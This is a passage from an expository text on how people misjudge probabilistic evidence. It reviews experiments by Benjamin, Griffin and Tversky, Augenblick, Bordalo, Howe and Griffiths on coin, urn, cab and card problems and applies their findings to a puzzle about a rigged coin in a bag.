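Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, measured these ideas directly. They had a computer simulate a million sets of ten fair-coin tosses, then asked people how often various results had come up and paid them a little more for accurate answers. The first experiment had 104 participants from a food court in Pittsburgh, and the second had 308 students at Berkeley.

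The true chance of ten heads is about 0.1%. The average belief about it varied greatly with how the researchers asked. The last column gives the answer to the standard puzzle you would get by using each belief in place of the true figure.

| Question | Chance of ten heads, food court | Chance of ten heads, students | Implied answer to the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide 100% among all results from 0 to 10 heads | 2.8% | 2.4% | 3.5% and 4.0% |
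| How often does exactly this result happen? | 18% | 4% | 0.6% and 2.4% |
| How often does another head follow a run of heads? (answers multiplied together) | 0.005% | 0.01% | 95% and 91% |

The high figures in the first two rows come partly from the answer categories. People tend to spread probability across whatever options they see, which gives rare results too much probability. In the food court, the average estimate for exactly five heads fell from 39% to 20% as the number of categories rose from two to eleven. When the researchers asked about each of the eleven results separately, the answers there added up to 345%.

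The third row reflects the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails becomes more likely after a run of heads. On average, participants thought that a coin that had just landed heads nine times had only about a one-in-three chance of landing heads on the next flip. The median answer was close to 50%, so a large minority pulled the average down. This mistake should make people react too strongly to a run of heads, because they think a fair coin is less likely to produce one than it really is.

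After allowing for the effect of the answer categories, Benjamin and colleagues concluded that people's beliefs about ten tosses are roughly right. Their main evidence is a question that divided the results into five almost equally probable categories: 0–3, 4, 5, 6, and 7–10 heads. The correct probabilities are 17%, 21%, 25%, 21% and 17%, and the students' average estimates were 16%, 18%, 32%, 18% and 16%. This is good evidence about ordinary results but weaker evidence about ten heads, which shares a category with much more common results.

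The mistake is plain in longer series. A fair coin tossed 1,000 times has a 99.8% chance of landing heads between 451 and 549 times, but both groups put the chance at about 40%. People who believe this will think a fair coin could easily produce a lopsided result in 1,000 tosses, so they will learn far too little from seeing one.

### The share of heads and the number of tosses

Those answers about 1,000 tosses resemble the ones people give about ten. Kahneman and Tversky found this in 1972, when they asked three groups how often various proportions of boys would occur among 10, 100 or 1,000 births. The groups gave almost the same distribution, although the proportion of boys stays much closer to half in large samples. Benjamin and colleagues got the same result with 10, 1,000 and a million coin tosses. If people expect proportions to vary as much in large samples as in small ones, they will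 fail to see why a large sample is better evidence.

Griffin and Tversky tested this directly in their 1992 paper on spun coins, in which they also varied the prior. Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), a progress report to the US Air Force, includes an early draft of the paper. The researchers told 16 Stanford students that a coin lands on one side three times out of five when spun, without saying which side. The students saw various numbers of heads and tails and judged how likely it was that the coin favoured heads. The student with the most accurate answers won $20.

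Each head multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The correct answer therefore depends only on how many more heads there are than tails, whatever the total number of spins. The students' median answers depended heavily on the total:

| Heads minus tails | Correct answer | Median answers (heads–tails) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 63% (2–1), 60% (3–2), 55% (5–4), 54.5% (9–8) |
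| 3 | 77% | 85% (3–0), 80% (4–1), 67% (6–3), 59.5% (10–7) |
| 5 | 88% | 92.5% (5–0), 77% (7–2), 64.5% (11–6), 60% (19–14) |

Five heads out of five and 19 heads out of 33 are equally good evidence, but the median answer was 92.5% for five out of five and 60% for 19 out of 33. Griffin and Tversky call the share of heads the strength of the evidence and the number of spins its weight. (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler instead use "strength" for everything that affects the likelihood ratio.) Griffin and Tversky fitted the medians with a formula in which the two should count equally. The draft gives a coefficient of 1.0 for the share of heads and 0.17 for the number of spins, so the share counted almost six times as much.

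This helps to explain Edwards's results. A sample of eight red chips and four blue is fairly large but not very lopsided, which is the kind of evidence people underrate. Its share of red chips is 67%, not far below the answers people give. In earlier research mentioned in the draft, people answered similar problems with the sample proportion.

People who overreact to a short run of heads can give too little weight to a long one. The students overreacted to three heads out of three and five out of five, but a coefficient of 0.17 implies that their response would grow very little as the run got longer. Going from three heads to ten should multiply the logarithm of the odds by 3.3, but for these students it would multiply it by only about 1.2.

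Another experiment in the draft varied how different the two coins were. Fifty students saw between seven and ten heads in 12 spins, and judged whether they came from a coin that lands heads 60% of the time or from an alternative. When the alternative was a fair coin, even ten heads justified only 80% confidence in the 60% coin, and the median answer was 85%. When the alternative was a coin that lands heads 25% of the time, seven heads justified 95% confidence, but the median answer was 65%. The students seem to have judged how well the heads fitted the 60% coin and paid little attention to how badly they fitted the alternative.

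In the rigged-coin puzzle, two heads and ten heads both fit the double-headed coin perfectly. Ten heads are stronger evidence for that coin only because a fair coin is much less likely to produce them. Someone who considers only the fit with the double-headed coin will miss the extra evidence in the longer run.

People's reluctance to state probabilities near 0 or 100% can look like base-rate neglect. It can also look like underinference when the correct answer is extreme, as it is for Edwards's bags. But it can't explain the answers about spun coins, because the students said 54.5% when the correct answer was only 60%, and were willing to say 92.5% when it was 88%.

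### Overreacting to weak evidence

Augenblick and colleagues filled the gap they had noticed in earlier research. In their first experiment, 500 people recruited online saw two decks of cards. The green deck had more spades than diamonds, and the purple deck had more diamonds than spades. A computer chose one of the decks with equal probability and showed one card from it. Participants then gave the chance that the card had come from each deck, and better answers improved their chance of a $100 bonus.

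The researchers measured the strength of the evidence, S, as the size of the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They varied the mix of cards to test 16 strengths between 0.02 and 3.00. At the weakest, the card was 1.02 times as probable from one deck as from the other, and at the strongest it was 20 times as probable. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the exact answer hard to work out mentally.

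Almost everyone moved in the right direction, and on average people treated stronger evidence as stronger. But they distinguished too little between weak and strong evidence, treating the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were and the strongest as only about two-thirds as strong. People went from overreacting to underreacting at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, where the correct answer was 64%. Earlier experiments had mostly used stronger evidence than this, which explains why they mostly found underinference.

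When the two decks had identical contents, the card carried no information, and 96% of participants answered exactly 50%. So the overreaction to weak evidence was not just a habit of always moving a little away from 50%.

The researchers explain the pattern with a model of someone who knows which way the evidence points but has only a rough idea of how strong it is. Because the estimate is rough, the person adjusts it towards a strength that seems typical. As a result, the person overestimates weak evidence and underestimates strong evidence.

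In the version they fitted to the data, the adjustment takes place on a logarithmic scale:

log(perceived strength) = log k + b × log S

or, without the logarithms,

perceived strength = k × Sᵇ

The exponent b shows how much notice the person takes of the actual strength. If b and k were both 1, perception would be perfect, and if b were 0, all evidence would seem equally strong. The model also says where b comes from. Suppose that the logarithm of strength varies from problem to problem with variance v, and that the person's estimate of it has an error with variance e. Then

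b = v ÷ (v + e)

so the noisier the estimate, the smaller b becomes. The constant k depends mainly on the strength that the person regards as typical. (This b is not the weight on the evidence in the earlier formula, which stays the same however strong the evidence is. Here the effective weight falls as the strength rises.)

The estimates were k = 0.88 and b = 0.76, which implies that e was about a third of v. A card 20 times as probable from one deck as from the other has a strength of 3.00. Under the formula, it feels like 2.03, a likelihood ratio of 7.6, so the person answers 88% instead of 95%. A strength of 0.02 feels like 0.045, which turns a correct answer of 50.5% into 51.1%. The second error is tiny in percentage points, but someone who constantly gets weak evidence will keep making it.

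Other findings also fit a noisy estimate. The effect was larger in the early rounds, among participants whose answers varied more erratically, and among those who did worse on a short test of whether people check a tempting answer. None of these findings measures the noise directly, so they support the model but don't establish that it describes how people think.

The pattern also held when the problem changed. In a second experiment, again with 500 people, the priors were one half, one third and one quarter, and people still overreacted to weak cards and underreacted to strong ones. In a third, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chances of winning at different points in a game. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence about who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the last quarter, which are much stronger evidence.

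The researchers then looked at betting on about 260,000 sporting events and at some 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index. Nobody knows the correct probabilities in these markets, but over- and underreaction can be tested without them. A belief that starts at 25% has a variance of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If people update it correctly, the squared changes in the belief will add up to 0.1875 on average by the time the outcome is known, however the news arrives. A larger total suggests overreaction, and a smaller one suggests underreaction. In both markets, the implied probabilities moved too much when the outcome was far off and the news was weak. Near the end they generally moved too little, though in the options market they sometimes moved by about the right amount.

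The evidence from markets is less direct, because prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk and the researchers had to use the time remaining as a stand-in for the strength of the news. But the same reversal appeared among paid participants judging cards, fans judging basketball and traders with money at stake, so it is unlikely to be specific to card puzzles.

### Ten heads as one signal or ten

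The formula can roughly estimate how strong ten heads might seem as evidence to someone who doesn't calculate. A single head has a likelihood ratio of 2 and a strength of 0.69, well within the tested range. Ten heads have a strength of 6.93, more than twice the highest value tested, so what follows is only an illustration. It also assumes that the person gives the base rate its full weight.

If the person takes the ten heads as one piece of evidence, their perceived strength is

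0.88 × 6.93^0.76 ≈ 3.83

which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 46 instead of 1,024. The odds on the double-headed coin become 46 to 999, and the answer is about 4%.

If the person judges each head separately and updates after every toss, the perceived strength of each is

0.88 × 0.69^0.76 ≈ 0.67

Ten of these add up to 6.66, a likelihood ratio of about 780, which gives an answer of about 44%, close to the correct 51%. People should judge a single head almost correctly because it is close to the point where overreaction turns into underreaction. Even after ten tosses, such small errors change the answer only a little.

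The symmetrical decks in the main experiment are not an ideal model for the puzzle, in which one coin is fair and the other always lands heads. Augenblick and colleagues also tried pairs of decks in which one had roughly equal numbers of spades and diamonds and the other did not. This is closer to the coin problem, and the distortion was greater, with k = 0.84 and b = 0.56. Using these values makes the contrast starker:

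| How the person judges the ten heads | Symmetrical decks | One deck nearly even |
|---|---|---|
| As one piece of evidence | Ratio 46, answer 4% | Ratio 12, answer 1% |
| One head at a time | Ratio 780, answer 44% | Ratio 940, answer 48% |

The toss-by-toss figures are probably too optimistic. Participants reacted less to several cards than to a single card of the same total strength, much as Griffin and Tversky had found with the number of spins. To reach 44%, a person would have to update the odds after each head and start from the new odds at the next toss. Someone who reads "ten heads in a row" in a puzzle has little reason to do this, since the puzzle presents the whole run at once.

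Failing to see how evidence accumulates can also affect what information people choose to get. In an experiment described in an earlier version of their paper, from March 2023, Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy up to three cards before answering. Participants bought more weak cards and fewer strong ones than would have earned them the most.

### When the evidence has several features

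The strength of the evidence from a series of tosses depends on several things, including the number of tosses, the share of heads and how different the coins are. A person may notice one of these and neglect another. In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) propose a model in which people start from an idea, based on experience, of how strong such evidence usually is. They then adjust it for each feature of the problem, but only as far as they pay attention to that feature. The paper reports experiments that support this model.

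People who neglect just one feature show the familiar pattern of overreacting to weak evidence and underreacting to strong evidence. Neglecting several features can make this pattern worse, but it can also lead people to overreact to both weak and strong evidence, because insensitivity to one feature can make them too sensitive to another.

Griffin and Tversky's spun coins illustrate how this could happen. If people treat every sample as middling in size, they will make too much of the share of heads in a sample of three, whatever that share is. The students did overreact to both samples of three, answering 63% instead of 60% for two heads and a tail, and 85% instead of 77% for three heads. With 17 spins they underreacted every time, even to nine heads and eight tails, which is evidence just as weak as two heads and a tail. A single switching point between weak and strong evidence can't describe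 these answers, because whether the students overreacted or underreacted depended on the number of spins.

This makes it harder to predict how people will respond to ten heads. Someone struck by every toss being heads might overreact, while someone who thinks of "a run of heads" without much regard for its length will probably underreact. The two-deck formula describes an average across many people and many single-card problems, and it has no separate term for the length of a run.

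### Why ten doublings are hard to feel

Most people can double 1 ten times without help and get 1,024, but sensing the size of the product without going through the steps is difficult. The tenth head raises the likelihood ratio from 512 to 1,024, adding slightly more than the first nine did together, but it looks like any other head. Someone who goes by the length of the run might feel that ten heads are about twice as convincing as five, which is true on a logarithmic scale. But the likelihood ratio for ten heads is 32 times the ratio for five, and the ratio is what has to be weighed against 999 fair coins.

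In the coin-toss survey, the students' median answer for the next toss was 50% after every length of run. Multiplying ten of those 50% chances gives the correct chance of ten heads in a row, 1 in 1,024. But when Benjamin and colleagues asked the same students for the chance of ten heads directly, the average answer was about 4%, or 1 in 25. A student who used that figure in the rigged-coin puzzle would multiply the odds that the coin was rigged by 25 instead of 1,024, and would conclude that it was almost certainly fair.

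## Answering with one number instead of combining two

The weighted version of Bayes' rule describes someone who combines the prior with the evidence but gives one or both too little weight. Many people seem instead to give one number from the question as their answer, and different people choose different numbers. You can't see this from a group's average weight, because if half the group gives the prior full weight and the other half ignores it, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone had given it half weight.

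### The same problem with urns and with taxicabs

Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use Statistics*, gave people one problem in two forms. In the urn version, urn A holds 80% green balls and 20% blue, and urn B holds the reverse. A computer picks urn A with probability 25% and urn B otherwise, then draws a ball, which is green. People were asked how likely it is that the ball came from urn A. The other version is the cab problem with the same numbers, in which 25% of the cabs are Green and a witness who is right 80% of the time reports a Green cab.

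In both versions the prior odds are 1 to 3 and the likelihood ratio is 4, so the posterior odds are 4 to 3 and the correct answer is 57%. The researchers recruited participants online and paid a bonus for answers within five percentage points of the correct one. They gave the urn version to 480 people and the cab version to 199.

Many people answered the urn version with 25%, which is the base rate, or 80%, which is the likelihood of a green ball from urn A, and others answered 50%. The average was 52%, which looks like a slight underreaction to the green ball, but hardly anyone gave that answer. A group split evenly between 25% and 80% would average 52.5%, which is close to the correct answer, even though nobody in the group was close.

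In the cab version, many more people answered about 80%, and the cluster at 50% almost disappeared. The average rose above 57%, so someone who saw only the averages would conclude that people underreact to balls and overreact to witnesses. When the researchers gave both versions to the same people, much of the change came from individuals who switched from answering with the base rate to answering with the likelihood. People were fairly consistent between similar problems, but they could switch clusters when the same numbers came with a new story.

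These clusters also appear outside online surveys. Sunde, Dohmen and colleagues (2010) tested a representative sample of the German population in *The Non-Use of Bayes Rule* and found that only a small fraction answered in line with Bayes' rule. Most neglected either the base rate or the new information.

### A model of selective attention

Bordalo and colleagues explain the clusters by what people notice. In their model, a person pictures each hypothesis using only some of its features, works out the probability of those features from the numbers in the question, and scales the results to add up to 100%. The urn problem gives probabilities for two features: which urn the computer picks, and what colour of ball comes out of that urn.

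Someone who considers both the choice of urn and the colour drawn gets the right answer. The chance of picking urn A and drawing green is 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.20, and the chance of picking urn B and drawing green is 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.15. Dividing 0.20 by the total, 0.35, gives a 57% chance that a green draw came from urn A. Someone who considers only the choice of urn compares 0.25 with 0.75 and answers 25%, while someone who considers only the colour compares 0.8 with 0.2 and answers 80%. Someone who considers neither has no reason to prefer either urn and answers 50%.

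People can also reach 80% another way. Urn A is mostly green and urn B mostly blue, and 80% of all draws match their urn's main colour. A person who notices that the green ball matches urn A may give this 80% as the answer, although it is the answer to a different question.

What a person notices depends on three things, which the model adds together: how sharply a feature favours one hypothesis (its contrast), how strongly the wording brings it to mind (its prominence), and a random term that differs between people. If p and q are the probabilities that someone would give to the two hypotheses before scaling them, then

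contrast = |p − q| ÷ (p + q)

The choice of urn has a contrast of 0.5 and the colour a contrast of 0.6. Picturing both together is correct but least striking, with a contrast of only 0.05 ÷ 0.35, or 0.14, because the base rate and the ball favour different urns and nearly cancel.

The standard coin puzzle is a more extreme case. The contrast is 0.998 for the bag alone, 0.998 for the ten heads alone, and 0.012 for the two together. If the model holds for numbers this extreme, people should be even more tempted to use just one number in the coin puzzle than in the urn problem.

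The model's weak point is prominence, because the researchers have no formula for it. An analyst could explain any cluster of answers afterwards by saying that the wording made some feature prominent. However, the model also predicts where wrong answers should fall, which makes it easier to test.

Bordalo and colleagues tested one such prediction with sequences of coin tosses. They told people that each of 100 sequences from a fair coin was either six heads or tails-heads-tails-heads-heads-tails, and asked how many were of each kind. The two sequences are equally probable, so the best guess is 50 of each. But a person who attends only to the share of heads will compare six heads with all 20 sequences that have three heads, and so would give six heads a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%. When the researchers lengthened the sequences from two tosses to six, the share of people who answered exactly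 50% fell from 55% to 41%, and answers around 5% became more common.

### Measuring what people noticed

Bordalo and colleagues also tried to measure attention directly. After each urn or cab problem, participants described in their own words how they had reached their answer, then picked the features they had attended to from a list. A language model, GPT-3.5, recorded which features they seemed to have considered in their written descriptions. Each of the 2,061 participants answered one of six versions. In each version, between 68% and 78% of answers were at the base rate, the likelihood or 50%, or close to the correct answer.

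The items people picked from the list matched their answers well. Among people who saw the same version, those who picked only the choice of urn were about 42 percentage points more likely to answer with the base rate. Those who picked only the colour or the match were about 41 points more likely to answer with the likelihood. But people who picked both the urn and the colour were only 13 points more likely to be right, so noticing both numbers evidently doesn't ensure that a person will combine them correctly.

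Participants might have ticked the items on the list that fitted the answer they had just given. Their written explanations are less open to this objection, and helped predict the answers even after the researchers had taken the ticked items into account. But participants also wrote these explanations after answering, so better evidence comes from changing the problem's wording and seeing whether attention and answers change together.

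One rewording kept the statistics the same but called the containers the Green Jar and the Blue Jar, and said that a marble matched its jar's colour about 80% of the time. The ratio of answers at the likelihood to answers at the base rate rose from 0.8 with the original wording to 2.2 with the new one. The share of people who reported attending to both the jar and the colour fell from 22% to 4%.

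The researchers also changed the cab story in the opposite direction. They described the witness as "very unreliable" but kept the accuracy at 80%, and stressed that a large majority of cabs were Blue. More people then answered with the base rate and fewer with the likelihood. This test is less convincing because a sensible reader might take "very unreliable" as a hint that the 80% was too high.

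Leaving a hypothesis out of the question also had a large effect. When Bordalo and colleagues asked only how likely it was that the ball came from urn A, without mentioning urn B, the share of people who answered 20% rose from 7% to 19%. That 20% is the chance of picking urn A and drawing a green ball from it (0.25 × 0.8). These people multiplied the two numbers correctly but did not compare the result with the 15% chance of picking urn B and drawing a green ball from it. Their answer was below the 25% base rate, even though the green ball was evidence for urn A.

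### Do people blend the numbers or choose between them?

The rival account is that each person combines both numbers but gives one or both too little weight. A single answer can't show which account is right, because many pairs of weights produce the same answer. In the urn problem, someone who answers 50% might be giving a weight of 1 to the prior and 0.79 to the ball, or 0.5 and 0.4, or no weight to either.

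In *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by asking people for a whole distribution instead of one number. Participants saw a picture of a bag of red and blue chips and adjusted eleven bars to show how likely they thought it was that 0% of the chips were red, that 10% were, and so on up to 100%. In the main part of the first experiment, 107 people set the bars before seeing any chips, again after seeing four red chips and one blue, and a third time after seeing as many further chips as they wanted.

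The researchers then looked for the two weights that best turned each person's first chart into their later one. If x is a possible share of red chips, the height of the later chart at x should be proportional to

[β × first chart + (1 − β) × flat chart] × x^(γ × red chips) × (1 − x)^(γ × blue chips)

A person with β = 1 fully uses the chart they drew at the start, and a person with β = 0 proceeds as if it were flat. The weight γ is how much each chip counts, so with γ = 0.5 the five chips have the effect of two and a half. The two weights affect the later chart differently, so a chart can distinguish their effects when a single number can't. Neglecting the prior shifts the chart's peak or changes its shape, while underweighting the chips lowers the peak.

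Most people used their prior either fully or hardly at all, as one would expect if people fall into types. After five chips, 51% had a β below 0.1, 18% had one above 0.9, and only 31% were in between. The weight on the chips varied more from person to person, and about half of the participants gave the chips too little weight.

But the results count against the idea that people use one number instead of the other. If they did, those who ignored the prior should have relied heavily on the chips, and those who used the prior should have neglected them. Howe and colleagues expected this trade-off, but found that whether someone ignored the prior did not predict how they treated the chips. The correlation between β and γ after five chips was 0.04, and it was not statistically significant in any of the three experiments.

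The pattern also depended on where the prior came from. In the third experiment, the researchers gave some participants a ready-made chart as the prior, and 26% of them ignored it while 41% gave it full weight, so stating the prior made people more likely to use it. In the second experiment, where the supplied chart peaked at 80% red, 39% ignored it, only 3% gave it full weight, and most people were in between. These intermediate weights, which would suggest blending, are less trustworthy than the others because the evidence, four red chips out of five, also pointed to 80%. Howe and colleagues note that their method needs the prior and the evidence to peak in different places.

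Several of Bordalo and colleagues' results are hard to explain if people blend the two numbers with fixed weights. In one pair of urn problems, the base rate was 15% and the likelihood was either 70% or 90%. The stronger evidence raised the correct answer from 29% to 61%. Someone who gives the drawn ball no weight will answer 15% in both problems, so with fixed weights the share of people giving that answer should have stayed the same. It fell from 33% to 23%, while the share answering with the likelihood rose from 16% to 23%. The stronger evidence had apparently led some people to stop using the base rate.

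More evidence of the same kind had surprisingly little effect. In the original urn problem, drawing two green balls instead of one should raise the answer from 57% to 84%. The average answer was 52.6%, not measurably higher than after one ball, and 74% of people still answered 25%, 80% or 50%. After five green balls and four blue ones, the correct answer is 57% again, because each blue ball cancels a green one. But 40% of people answered with the base rate, compared with 27% after a single green ball. More people seem to have disregarded the balls when the colors were mixed.

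*Heterogeneity of Rules in Bayesian Reasoning* (2023) argues that the answers to a problem should form a single peak if everyone uses the same process, such as weighing the numbers and adding them, and several peaks if people use a variety of rules. The study examined more than 10,000 answers to 106 problems from earlier research and found that five simple rules and Bayes' rule could together account for 64% of the answers.

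The evidence for distinct types is therefore good, but it doesn't cover everyone. Between a fifth and a third of the answers in Bordalo and colleagues' experiments fell outside the main clusters, and partial neglect of the prior was also common in Kong and colleagues' study of boxes and balls. The form of the question may matter too. An urn problem that states 25% and 80% contains two numbers people can give as their answer. Augenblick and colleagues' card decks contained no such number, and participants' average response rose with the strength of the evidence. Perhaps people copy a plausible number if the problem states one and otherwise make a rough estimate.

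### What each type would answer in the coin puzzle

Each way of answering the urn problem has a counterpart in the standard coin puzzle.

| What the solver does | Urn problem | Coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the base rate | 25% | 0.1% |
| Uses only the evidence | 80% | 99.9% |
| Uses neither | 50% | 50% |
| Multiplies the base rate by the likelihood and stops | 20% | 0.1% |
| Gives both half their proper weight | 54% | 50.3% |
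| Combines both correctly | 57% | 50.6% |

The urn problem gives a different answer for each of the six, but the coin puzzle effectively gives only three, because few people would distinguish 50% from 50.3% or 50.6%.

The answer 0.1% may come from someone who thinks that only one coin in 1,000 is rigged and that the ten heads were luck. It may also come from someone who took the heads into account by multiplying the double-headed coin's base rate by its likelihood. That coin is certain to produce ten heads, so the result is 1/1,000 × 1 = 1/1,000. This solver stopped before working out how often a fair coin would produce ten heads. The puzzle may encourage this mistake because its question is usually only about the double-headed coin, just as the shortened urn question was only about urn A.

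The answer 99.9% often rests on a plausible argument that because a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row only once in 1,024 tries, there is only a 1 in 1,024 chance that this coin is fair. The premise is true, but the conclusion commits the inverse fallacy, which may also lie behind the answer of 80% in the cab problem. The chance of ten heads from a fair coin is 1/1,024, but the chance that a coin with ten heads is fair is 999/2,023, or 49%. The bag holds 999 fair coins, so drawing one of them and getting ten heads is almost as likely as drawing the rigged coin. In court the same mistake is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. A prosecutor argues that because an innocent person would match the forensic evidence only once in a thousand times, the defendant has only a one in a thousand chance of being innocent.

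A person can also reach 99.9% by ignoring the base rate, which amounts to treating the two kinds of coin as equally likely at the start. The two errors can be told apart with a problem in which the rigged coin lands heads 90% of the time and the evidence is five heads in a row. The correct answer is about 2%. A solver who starts from even odds will say 95%, while one who gives the rigged coin's chance of five heads as the answer will say 59%. The test isn't perfect, because a solver who applies the inverse fallacy to the fair coin will say 31/32, or 97%, which is close to 95%.

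The answer 50% is the most ambiguous of the three. It may be a correct calculation, rounded off. It may come from reasoning that the coin is either rigged or not, so the chance must be one half, which would give the same answer for any bag and any number of heads. Some people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. Others may feel torn between 0.1% and 99.9% and settle in the middle. Bordalo and colleagues found a cluster of answers at 50% in the urn version, which resembles the coin puzzle more than the cab version does.

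### Why ten heads make a poor test

In the standard coin puzzle, a guess of 50% can't be told apart from a good answer, because the correct answer is 1,024/2,023, or about 50.6%. Bordalo and colleagues paid a bonus for answers within five percentage points of the correct one. By that rule, 50% would be wrong in the urn problem but right in the coin puzzle. A solver who gives the exact fraction has clearly worked it out, but one who says "about half" may have done no reasoning.

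Blending can also produce the right answer by luck, as it does with weights of 0.5 on both the prior and the evidence. If both weights are w, the weighted formula simplifies to

answer in odds = (correct odds)ʷ

Since the correct odds after ten heads are nearly even, any w from 0 to 1 gives an answer between 50% and 50.6%. With other numbers of heads, the same weights give obviously wrong answers. The table shows the answers for a bag of 1,000 coins when both weights are 0.5, and the answers of someone who starts from even odds and uses only the heads.

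| Heads in a row | Correct answer | Half weight on both | Heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 15% | 97% |
| 8 | 20% | 34% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 51% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 12 | 80% | 67% | 99.98% |
| 15 | 97% | 85% | 99.997% |

Someone who uses only the bag will always say 0.1%, and someone who treats "rigged" and "not rigged" as equally likely will always say 50%.

Testing people with five or 15 heads would identify those who guess 50% or halve the weights. But a person who ignores the bag is nearly right after 15 heads, and a person who ignores the tosses is nearly right after five. Eight or 12 heads make better tests because the correct answers, 20% and 80%, are at least 13 points from every other answer in their rows, and even further from 0.1% and 50%.

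Even then, one question isn't enough to measure both weights. A person who gives the prior a weight of 0.6 and the evidence a weight of 0.5 will correctly answer 20% after eight heads. After 12 heads, the same person will answer 50%, but the correct answer is 80%. Comparing the two answers reveals the weight on the evidence, because four more heads should multiply the odds by 16, and this person multiplies them by only 4. A third question, with 12 heads and a bag of 10,000 coins, reveals the weight on the prior. The larger bag should divide the odds by about 10, taking the correct answer from 80% to 29%, but this person divides them by about 4.

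This proposal follows from the arithmetic, not from an experiment. It assumes that a person uses the same weights for all three questions. Howe and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, since people neglected the prior more in some conditions than in others. Someone who sees the three questions in a row may also notice what changed between them and start paying attention to a number they would otherwise have ignored. Giving each question to a separate group would avoid this, but would show only the mix of answers in each group, not the weights any one person used.

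## Fast intuition and slow calculation

The best-known explanation for answers like 99.9% is that people accept a quick impression without checking it. Kahneman and the psychologists Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich each developed versions of this idea, called dual-process or two-system theories. System 1 supplies the first answer. System 2 depends on working memory, the limited capacity to hold and manipulate information in mind. System 2 can correct the first answer, but people often use it too little or not at all. On this view, people make mistakes because they fail to override their intuitive response (Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler, *Are we good at detecting conflict during reasoning?*, 2012).

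In the coin puzzle, a quick answer might come from similarity, because a double-headed coin always produces ten heads in a row, or from surprise, because a fair coin rarely does. Neither impression depends on how many fair coins are in the bag. The standard theory therefore predicts that first answers will be close to certainty, and about the same for a bag of 100 coins as for a bag of 10,000. It also predicts that people will consider the number of fair coins only if they reason further, and that this will bring their answers closer to 51%.

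The theory explains the answer 0.1% less well. It says that using the base rate requires System 2, yet anyone can get 0.1% by copying "one in 1,000" from the question. In the urn problem that Bordalo and colleagues studied, people who answered with the base rate were further from the correct answer than those who answered with the likelihood.

Research on coincidences, and on problems in which a base rate conflicts with a description, suggests that people are sensitive to base rates even when they judge without calculating. This is evidence against another implication of the theory, that people ignore base rates unless they calculate.

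### How long a run arouses suspicion

Griffiths and colleagues' remark that five heads look like a coincidence and ten look suspicious describes a reaction that people have without multiplying anything. A formula expresses their way of working back from suspicion to a prior. If n is the number of heads at which a person becomes suspicious, and θ is the posterior odds at which suspicion begins, then

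prior odds on a trick coin = θ ÷ 2ⁿ

If suspicion begins at even odds, θ is 1. A person who is suspicious after ten heads must have prior odds of at least 1 to 1,024, and a person who isn't suspicious after five must have prior odds below 1 to 32. The bag's odds of 1 to 999 fall just inside this range.

We can't infer someone's prior from the number of heads it takes to make them suspicious unless we also know the odds at which they become suspicious and how much weight they give each head. If someone becomes suspicious after ten heads, at odds of 1 to 9 that the coin is rigged, and weighs the heads correctly, their prior odds were 1 to 9,216. If someone else becomes suspicious after ten heads at even odds, but gives the heads half their proper weight, the heads multiply their odds by only 32, so their prior odds were 1 to 32.

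The tutorial presents the contrast between five and ten heads as an everyday observation. Griffiths (2004), in *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories*, tested the underlying idea with sets of 100 tosses. He defines a coincidence as an event that supports a hypothesis, but too weakly to overcome the hypothesis's low prior odds. If the posterior odds are near even, the event is a suspicious coincidence. By this definition, ten heads from the bag of 1,000 coins are a suspicious coincidence, so a solver who feels suspicious but undecided has reacted correctly.

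In the experiment, 101 Stanford students read one of two stories. In one, scientists tossed a fair coin 100 times in front of each of several people who claimed they could influence it with psychic powers. In the other, scientists tested drugs meant to affect the sex of rats, and counted the males among 100 baby rats for each drug. The numbers were the same in both stories: 47, 51, 55, 59, 63, 70, 87 and 99 heads or males. Some students rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how likely the person was to have psychic powers or the drug was to work. The others decided whether each result was "just a coincidence" or "compelling evidence".

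To calculate how strong each result was, Griffiths compared pure chance with an influence of unknown strength. If all strengths are equally likely beforehand, every possible number of heads is equally likely as well, so each has a probability of 1/(n + 1) in n tosses. Under pure chance, k heads have a probability of C(n, k)/2ⁿ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the tosses land heads. Dividing the first by the second gives

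likelihood ratio = 2ⁿ ÷ [C(n, k) × (n + 1)]

For ten heads in ten tosses, this ratio is 1,024/11, or about 93. It is much lower than the 1,024 in the standard puzzle because a double-headed coin always produces ten heads, whereas most of the possible influences would sometimes allow a tail.

Students needed more extreme results to accept psychic powers than to accept that a drug worked. Griffiths used each student's answers to estimate the prior that would best explain them. Among those who chose between coincidence and evidence, the median prior was 0.0004 for psychic powers and 0.23 for the drugs. The ratings, which came from different students, gave similar medians of 0.0011 and 0.20. Applying Bayes' rule to the first pair of medians gives these probabilities of a real effect:

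| Heads or males in 100 | Likelihood ratio | Psychic powers | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.2 | 0.01% | 6% |
| 59 | 0.6 | 0.02% | 16% |
| 63 | 3.7 | 0.15% | 52% |
| 70 | 427 | 15% | 99% |
| 87 | 1.8 trillion | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A result of 70 should therefore seem like a coincidence in one story and near-proof in the other. Across the two stories, the more likely one group of students rated the effect, the smaller the share of the other group who called the result a coincidence, with a correlation of −0.98.

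The experiment supports the general idea better than the particular priors. None of the results lay between 70 and 87, where the likelihood ratio rises from 427 to 1.8 trillion. A student who switched from "coincidence" to "evidence" in that gap could have had a prior anywhere from about one in 400 to one in 1.8 trillion. The students also found 87 heads only about as convincing as 63 males, although the medians imply near-certainty for the first and 52% for the second. Perhaps some students would not accept psychic powers on any evidence, or perhaps they gave the most extreme results too little weight. Griffiths notes that their highest ratings were more cautious than the model predicted, as Edwards's work on conservatism would suggest.

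### Judging the strength of a coincidence

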